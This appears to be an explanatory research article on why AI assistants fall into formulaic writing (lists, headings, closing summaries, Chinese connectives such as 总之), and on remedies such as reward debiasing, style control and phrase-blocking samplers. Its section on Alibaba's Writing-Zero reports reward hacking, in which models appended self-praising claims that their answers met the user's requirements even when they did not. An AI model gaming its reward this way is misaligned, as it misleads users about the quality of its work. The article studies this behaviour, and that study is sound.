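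The reward models' training data also contained a preference for lists. When only one of two answers had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.64. With β = 0.1, a gap of that size would raise the share of answers with lists from 30% to 99.6%, even if the reward model did not amplify this preference. The chosen answers may have been better in other ways, so the 65.5% is probably not due to the list alone.

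To reduce each bias, the researchers added training pairs that contradict it. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. In one such pair, for instance, a plain good answer was preferred to a jargon-filled bad one. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed their accuracy on a general benchmark.

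Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and for structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The original reward models had already matched people's preference for lists, and training on the new pairs reduced the models' preference. A developer who wants fewer lists than raters choose can still train a reward model this way, but doing so deliberately departs from the raters' preferences rather than fixing an artifact.

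### When the plainer answer is better

Other English benchmarks test whether reward models put format ahead of correctness. Each question in *RM-Bench* has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer has three versions, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes as short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. In the "hard" comparisons, the correct answer is always in a plainer style than the incorrect one, so a reward model that relies on length or markdown will do badly.

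When *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models, even the leading ones struggled to do better than chance under this kind of interference. More recent results in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the problem persists. Five reward models scored between 44.6% and 60.0% on the hard comparisons, averaging 52.5%. These comparisons combine length with markdown, so the results can't be attributed to headings alone. They still show a fault, because a correct answer should beat an incorrect one regardless of layout.

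The *BiasReducer* study also used real votes in which a person had preferred an answer that was shorter and no more formatted than its rival. The five reward models matched the person's choice in only 20% to 51% of these cases. This is not strong evidence that reward models favour the template more than people do, because the researchers selected votes that went against the usual pattern. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a reward model can use only length to predict their choices. It will choose the longer answer every time and get all of the selected cases wrong. The low scores would be better evidence if the researchers had also reported how often the reward models agreed with votes for the longer answer.

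Length bias can persist in strong reward models, too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in five of them, and also found a bias toward the styles of particular models. Its test for length uses school maths questions, whose answers can be made much longer while staying correct. A reward model doesn't have to ignore length altogether, but extra words shouldn't make it prefer an incorrect answer.

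### Length in an early Chinese assistant

For the Chinese assistant ChatGLM, Hou and colleagues balanced the reward model's training data for length, then measured the average answer length in tokens before and after preference training.

| Version | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 255 | 306 |
| After direct preference optimization | 428 | 411 |
| After PPO | 237 | 380 |

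Three of the four trained versions wrote longer answers than before, despite the balancing. The paper says all four did, but its table shows that the small model's answers became slightly shorter with PPO. Both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) relied on the reward model, since the developers used its scores to build the pairs for DPO.

People also preferred the trained assistant. In a comparison on 400 Chinese instructions, evaluators chose the large PPO version 30% of the time and the untrained version 15%, and called the rest ties. In creative writing the split was 40% to 8%. The reward model may still have overvalued length, or the longer answers may have contained more useful content. To separate the two explanations, evaluators would have had to compare answers with and without the extra text.

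The large reward model agreed with people's choices on 65% of test pairs, but that figure doesn't show whether its errors tended to favour the template. The developers also didn't count headings, connectives or closing summaries, so length is the only feature of the template that the ChatGLM results provide evidence about.

### Chinese creative writing

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested reward models on Chinese writing more directly. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 600 Chinese and 1,200 English pairs of model-written texts, including stories, poems, speeches, product manuals and tutorials. They removed texts with serious errors and rejected pairs with large differences in length, so that the remaining pairs differed mostly in writing quality.

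Seven native Mandarin speakers scored the Chinese texts from 0 to 3. A score of 1 meant "formulaic". The guidelines compared such writing to a middle-school essay and gave the example of a text that starts every paragraph with a subheading. The annotators were therefore marking down something close to the template. In the Chinese pairs, the median score was 3 for preferred texts and 1 for rejected ones.

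The researchers then checked how often reward models agreed with the annotators. Standard reward models give a score directly, while reasoning reward models write out an evaluation first.

| Reward model | Type | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Standard | 53.5% | 46.8% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Standard | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | Standard | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| Skywork (Gemma 2 27B) | Standard | 51.2% | 46.8% |
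| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen 7B) | Reasoning | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen 14B) | Reasoning | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | Reasoning | 73.3% | 81.8% |

The paper's summary compares 52.7% for standard reward models with 81.8% for reasoning ones. The first figure is an average over both languages, but the second is the best model's score in English. In Chinese, standard models average 53.1% and reasoning models 62.1%, and one of the three reasoning models was no better than chance. Two of the standard models have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error.

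So the standard reward models hardly distinguished Chinese writing that experts admired from writing that experts often considered formulaic. Training an assistant on the models' scores would do little to discourage formulaic writing, but it wouldn't necessarily encourage it either. If the models had strongly favoured the template, and most of the rejected texts had used it, their accuracy would have been well below 50%.

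Length complicates this argument, because the preferred Chinese texts were still 28% longer on average than the rejected ones after matching. A reward model that favours longer texts would therefore have picked the preferred text more often, which could have hidden a tendency to favour formulaic structure. A score of 1 could also mean awkward wording or the wrong language, so it is not known how many of the rejected texts were templated.

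The results were more suspicious when general assistants acted as judges. Fourteen of them agreed with the annotators on an average of 52% of all the Chinese pairs, but all fourteen scored below 50% in one group of genres, which includes speeches, blog posts, popular-science articles and tutorials. Their average there was about 38%, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 28%. On the English texts in the same group, twelve of the fourteen scored above 50%.

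In these Chinese genres, AI judges tended to choose the text that the experts had rejected. Models often use headings and a concluding paragraph in these genres, so a liking for the template could be the reason. The judges may instead have disliked something in the texts the experts preferred, or favoured whichever text came first if the order wasn't balanced. The group contains only about a hundred Chinese pairs, but the texts already have human scores, so a researcher could count the headings and closing summaries in the ones the judges chose.

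### Answers that praise themselves

An experiment at Alibaba comes closest to showing a Chinese assistant gaining reward from an unnecessary ending. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models for creative writing, mainly on Chinese data. They noticed that models trained with a standard reward model often followed the requested text with an explanation of how well the text met the user's requirements, even when it didn't meet them.

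Unlike a paragraph beginning with 总之, this comments on the answer instead of repeating its points, but it appears in the same place and adds as little for the reader. The researchers call it *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

They started from the base version of Qwen3 32B and trained it in two ways, neither of which used example answers. The first used a standard reward model trained on about 200,000 of the company's preference pairs. The second, called Writing-Zero, used a reward model that compares two answers and writes a critique before scoring them. The table shows the share of unneeded explanation in the text of both finished models and of an in-house model trained on example answers.

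| Model | Average length | Unneeded explanation | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Trained on example answers | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The first model had no supervised fine-tuning, so its explanations can't have come from there. It could have picked up the habit in pretraining, and the paper gives no figure for the base model, so the table doesn't show how much reward training added. The two reward-trained models were also trained with different algorithms, so the reward model may not account for the whole gap. The model trained on examples wrote some of these explanations too, which suggests that the habit can have more than one source.

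The researchers say that reward models may favour such explanations, but they don't report scores for the same text with and without one, or ask people to compare the two. Their evidence for this is indirect. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the model trained with the standard reward model scored 8.87, higher than any other model they tested. On the company's own test, whose scoring agreed closely with human judgement, the same model scored 2.83, compared with 3.84 for Writing-Zero. Its answers had started turning into gibberish during training, so the explanations alone can't account for the low score.

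The standard reward model still predicted people's choices better than the one that writes critiques. It agreed with them 64.7% of the time on a test set of cultural and creative writing, against 57.5%, and 62.8% of the time on everyday texts such as messages and social media posts, against 54.8%. These tests use answers that people have already compared, but during reward training a model writes new answers and can find an ending that scores well before any rater can reject it.

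## What reduces the templates, and what do the remedies reveal about the cause?

Developers and researchers have tried to reduce formulaic writing by changing the reward, the way they rank models, the prompt, and the model's choice of words as it writes. Some of these remedies work in English, but nobody seems to have published a count of scaffolds, headings or closing summaries in Chinese answers before and after applying one of them.

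A successful remedy also might not reveal the cause. If a developer blocked the word 总之 (in sum), it would become rarer regardless of whether the model had learned it from school essays, another model or raters. A remedy is more informative if it removes one suspected cause and leaves the rest of training unchanged. Even OpenAI's removal of the reward that favoured goblins doesn't fully meet that condition, because the company also filtered its training data.

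### Rules against self-praise

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published some of the rules behind its K2 model's reward in a technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them itself by comparing pairs against written criteria, and this ranking supplies the reward.

Under one criterion, answers should be succinct, with brief paragraphs or compact lists, and should avoid long lists unless the task requires them. Another discourages flattery and commentary about the question. Two stricter rules forbid opening with praise, such as "Good question!", and any explanation of why the answer is good or how it meets the request.

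The last rule covers the self-praising endings that Jia and colleagues found at Alibaba. Moonshot says its stricter rules are meant to eliminate reward hacking. So two Chinese developers have treated self-justification as a way for models to gain reward without improving the answer. None of Moonshot's published rules mentions 首先 (first) or closing summaries, although the critic could treat a summary as unnecessary detail.

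Moonshot also set a maximum length for each type of task during reinforcement learning, and cut off and penalised answers that exceeded it. Moonshot says this made answers more concise, but gives no figures. Such a limit would discourage a closing summary only when the answer was close to the maximum.

*Kimi K2* doesn't compare the model with a version trained without these rules. On Moonshot's own test of open-ended Chinese questions, K2 won 65.4% of its comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, lost 17.0% and tied the rest. It won 59.6% of its comparisons with DeepSeek-V3. These figures measure overall preference, so they don't show whether K2 used fewer templates or whether the rules helped.

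Even if self-praise had disappeared, the old reward might not have been its source. Suppose a rule made the critic choose the answer without self-praise 90% of the time. By the formula used earlier, training with β = 0.1 would remove nearly all self-praise, even if the model had learned it entirely from example answers. To show that the old reward contributed, Moonshot would need evidence that self-praise increased during training without the rule.

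Moonshot admits that its criteria may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous. It attributes this partly to a ban on disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", though these appear in neither of the two strict rules it published. It also says that the critic rewards a single clear choice when users ask for a recommendation. Answers can lose useful caveats as a result. The remark about individual differences in the templated coffee answer was mostly padding, but a similar remark about a drug dose could be important.

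Other changes of tone can affect accuracy. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their scores on standard benchmarks held steady. A developer that trains an assistant to write more plainly should therefore test its accuracy as well as its style.

### Ranking models without their formatting

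A developer has less reason to add headings if they don't improve its model's ranking. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its users' votes. Its *style control* estimates how much length, headings, bold text and lists contribute to the votes, then ranks the models as if their answers were alike in these respects.

The method extends the Bradley–Terry model:

- P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + style advantage of A))

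The style advantage is a weighted sum of the two answers' differences in the four features. A regression estimates the weights and the models' strengths together. If a model wins more often against the same opponent when its answer contains a list, the regression attributes some of those wins to the list.

For example, the earlier rough conversion of Chatbot Arena votes suggested that when only one answer had a list, people chose it 58% of the time. If the list alone caused this, its advantage in log-odds would be ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. On a rating scale where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, a model that always used lists would then rate about 56 points above an equally good model that never did, and style control would remove those points.

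Style control can overcorrect because formatting and length can be related to quality. A model may use a list when the question calls for one, and a longer answer may contain more useful information. The regression can then attribute the effect of quality to style. Style control also doesn't change the answers themselves, so it can reduce templates only if developers respond to the adjusted ranking.

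A positive weight for headings would be evidence that voters like headings or something that tends to come with them. Weights estimated only from Chinese votes would be the most relevant, since Chinese and English voters may have different tastes. But the four features cover only part of the Chinese template. They exclude 首先 and 其次 (next), count a closing summary only as extra length, and may not include headings typed as plain text. A researcher could add a feature for closing summaries to test whether Chinese voters favor them.

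### Asking for plainer answers

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a different style. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and markdown and may repeat phrases across sessions. It offers a prompt that asks for concise paragraphs, with lists only for material that is parallel, sequential or easier to compare in a list. Another prompt tells the model to avoid canned transitions, concluding statements such as "In short", and contrasts with an alternative that nobody raised. The phrases to avoid include "it's worth noting", the English counterpart of 值得注意的是, which readers in Xu Ben's essay took for AI腔 (AI tone).

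OpenAI doesn't report how well these prompts work, and the examples are all in English. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) warn in *Antislop* that telling a model which words to avoid has limited effect and may backfire by drawing attention to them. But they base this on earlier research, and OpenAI says Astra follows instructions better than its previous models. The prompt about paragraphs may also avoid the problem because it describes the writing the developer wants.

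To test this in Chinese, a researcher could ask a model the same 200 questions with and without a request for plain paragraphs, then count the unneeded scaffolds, headings and summaries. The researcher should also check whether the plain answers left out anything useful. If the request worked, that would suggest the model can write plainly and the problem is its default style. Similarly, GPT-4 was able to polish its own literal translations into more natural Chinese. But the test wouldn't show which part of training had set the default.

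### Blocking phrases as the model writes

Paech and colleagues developed a method that doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction. They first had models answer 2,000 creative-writing prompts in English and looked for expressions that were much more common in the answers than in human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people did.

Their *Antislop Sampler* checks the text for forbidden patterns as the model writes. When it finds one, it goes back to the first token of the pattern, lowers that token's probability, and has the model choose again. The new probability is

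- old probability × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At 0.4, the sampler divides the probability by 10,000. If a model was about to begin its last paragraph with 总之 at a probability of 90%, the figure would fall to 0.009%, and it would almost certainly choose another opening.

Weaker bans allow a word when there is no good alternative. In one worked example, a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving, and the model gives the banned word "tapestry" a probability of 99%. A ban strength of 0.2 reduces this to 0.99%. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.05%. The sampler excludes it because it has less than a tenth of the leading candidate's probability, so the model still writes "tapestry".

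At full strength, the sampler removed all the forbidden patterns, and GPT-5 rated the writing slightly better than before. The sampler also eliminated "not X but Y" from the English writing of Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. The main drawback was that generation speed fell by 69% with 1,000 forbidden patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Blocking only a few Chinese connectives might reduce speed much less.

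To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues also trained the suppression into the model. Each training example stops just before a forbidden pattern would begin, and gives the unwanted next token and several acceptable ones. Their method, *final token preference optimization* (FTPO), raises the acceptable tokens above the unwanted one while keeping other probabilities close to their original values. They compared it with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) on Gemma:

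| Training | Forbidden patterns | Reduction in their use | Writing quality, out of 100 | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO made the writing worse and less varied while removing fewer of the patterns. Guo and colleagues had better results when they used DPO to make Chinese more natural, but they compared whole answers and weren't trying to suppress thousands of specific expressions. GPT-5 scored the quality, and its scores may differ from those readers would give, especially Chinese readers.

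Applying the sampler to Chinese would take more than a Chinese list. A ban on the characters 总之 would also interrupt phrases like 老总之前说过, which happen to contain them. The sampler could look for 首先 followed by 其次, but it would detect the pattern only on reaching 其次, then go back to 首先 and discard everything in between. The model might start again with 第一 ("first") and write the same three points.

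Successful suppression shows that the model had other ways to continue the sentence. It doesn't show why the model preferred the forbidden one.

### Structure can survive editing

An experiment on English fiction suggests that removing phrases may leave much of the template in place. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from 10,272 human short stories to prompts that could have produced them, then gave the prompts to five models. The resulting set of 61,608 stories averaged about 4,750 words per story. The researchers had a language model describe each story's plot, characters, use of time and other features, and trained a classifier to separate human from AI stories.

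The classifier scored an F1 of 93.2% using only narrative features, not stylistic ones. AI narrators explained the theme in 77% of stories, compared with 52% for human narrators. The AI stories also had fewer subplots, and the main character's own choices more often resolved them.

The researchers then had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories. It followed 25 examples from professional writers and rewrote passages with seven kinds of fault, including clichés, overwrought prose and redundant exposition. Detection fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, because the edits left most of the narrative structure intact.

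This isn't very surprising, since the editing worked on short passages and wasn't meant to change the plot. It also doesn't show that the structure can't be removed, because the researchers didn't ask Gemini to plan the stories differently. And a classifier can detect differences that readers don't notice or mind. Still, the result suggests that deleting 首先 and 总之 from Chinese answers may leave their structure intact. This fits 405游局's small test, in which the newest models had mostly lost the stock wording but kept a regular structure.

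In *“AI味”不是在一句话里，而是渗透了所有的文字* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet APPSO similarly argues that lists of AI phrases become outdated when a new model stops using them. It suggests asking whether an essay states its theme too soon, reduces a complex problem to a single cause, or ends by telling readers what it all means. APPSO also warns that the *StoryScope* results cover only English fiction. Researchers could run a corresponding experiment on Chinese answers by editing one set sentence by sentence, having a model plan another set from scratch, and counting the templates in both.

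Using a model to rewrite templated answers could also make them alike in a new way. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which AI rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity across a collection of texts by 21% to 50%.

Training on human examples may change more than editing does. Russell and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning models to imitate human style reduced the share of their creative writing that a detector flagged as AI from 97% to 3%. This suggests that examples can override many of the features detectors rely on, though they may not change the structure. If training on human examples removed the template from Chinese answers, that would be better evidence about the role of demonstration data than the effect of a phrase ban. Even then, the template might not have come from the original examples, because new examples could also override a habit learned from the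 reward.

### What developers changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed unclear writing in September 2026. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Sol and Luna covered stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unimportant detail, with before-and-after examples. On its release page for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic responded to complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing and said the model now gives its main point earlier. Giving the main point earlier would help with templated answers like the one about coffee.

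These were aims and selected examples, and neither company gave a rate for formulaic wording across all tasks or for templates in Chinese. Anthropic published a measurement of a related habit, sycophancy, which it defined to include excessive praise. In about 4,000 automated tests of each model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A model could improve on this scale and still end every Chinese answer with a summary.

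In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. If this works, an assistant should use headings for a long guide and leave them out of a two-sentence reply. The policy alone is not evidence that the models have learned to do this.

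Newer models don't always have plainer defaults. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as concise and direct, and suggested that developers of conversational products might need to specify warmth and formatting. For the later GPT-6 Astra, it offered prompts to reduce formatting. OpenAI didn't publish comparable counts for the two models, so the size of the change is unknown.

### From padding to shorthand

In October 2026, Chinese users were complaining about nearly the opposite of the template. Jay described waking up to a report from Claude that included 账本15/15全绿 ("ledger 15/15 all green"), apparently meaning that all fifteen checks had passed. Other reports included promises of 铁律 ("iron laws") and 红线 ("red lines"). Jay could read each word but not understand the reports, and found many similar complaints online, particularly about Claude Fable.

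These reports came from coding assistants, so they don't show that everyday Chinese answers had become too short. There is also no evidence that attempts to remove the template caused the shorthand. Jay suggests two other causes. One is too much training on code. The other is pressure to save tokens in the model's reasoning, which might then have affected its final answers. According to the article, a clipped "caveman" style can use 70% fewer tokens than ordinary prose. Both explanations are speculative, but if the second is right, any remedy that simply rewards shorter answers could encourage the same shorthand.

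Wu and colleagues cite a similar complaint from an English-speaking user. In a September post on the forum Hacker News, the user said GPT-6 Astra's prose was denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models, and suspected that the style was meant to save tokens. The post included no full prompts or answers.

Jay thought Opus 5.5 had largely stopped using the jargon. This matches Anthropic's stated aim but is only one user's impression. Jay still liked the older Opus 4.6 best, but found Gemini's answers readable, partly because of their indentation, lists and white space. Some formatting that makes a short answer feel templated can evidently help in a technical report.

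A measure that counts only 首先 ("first"), headings and total length would give 账本15/15全绿 ("ledger 15/15 all green") an excellent score, even though someone who hasn't seen the task may not understand it. Researchers testing a remedy should therefore also ask Chinese readers who haven't seen the task to explain what the answer means, and record how long they take.
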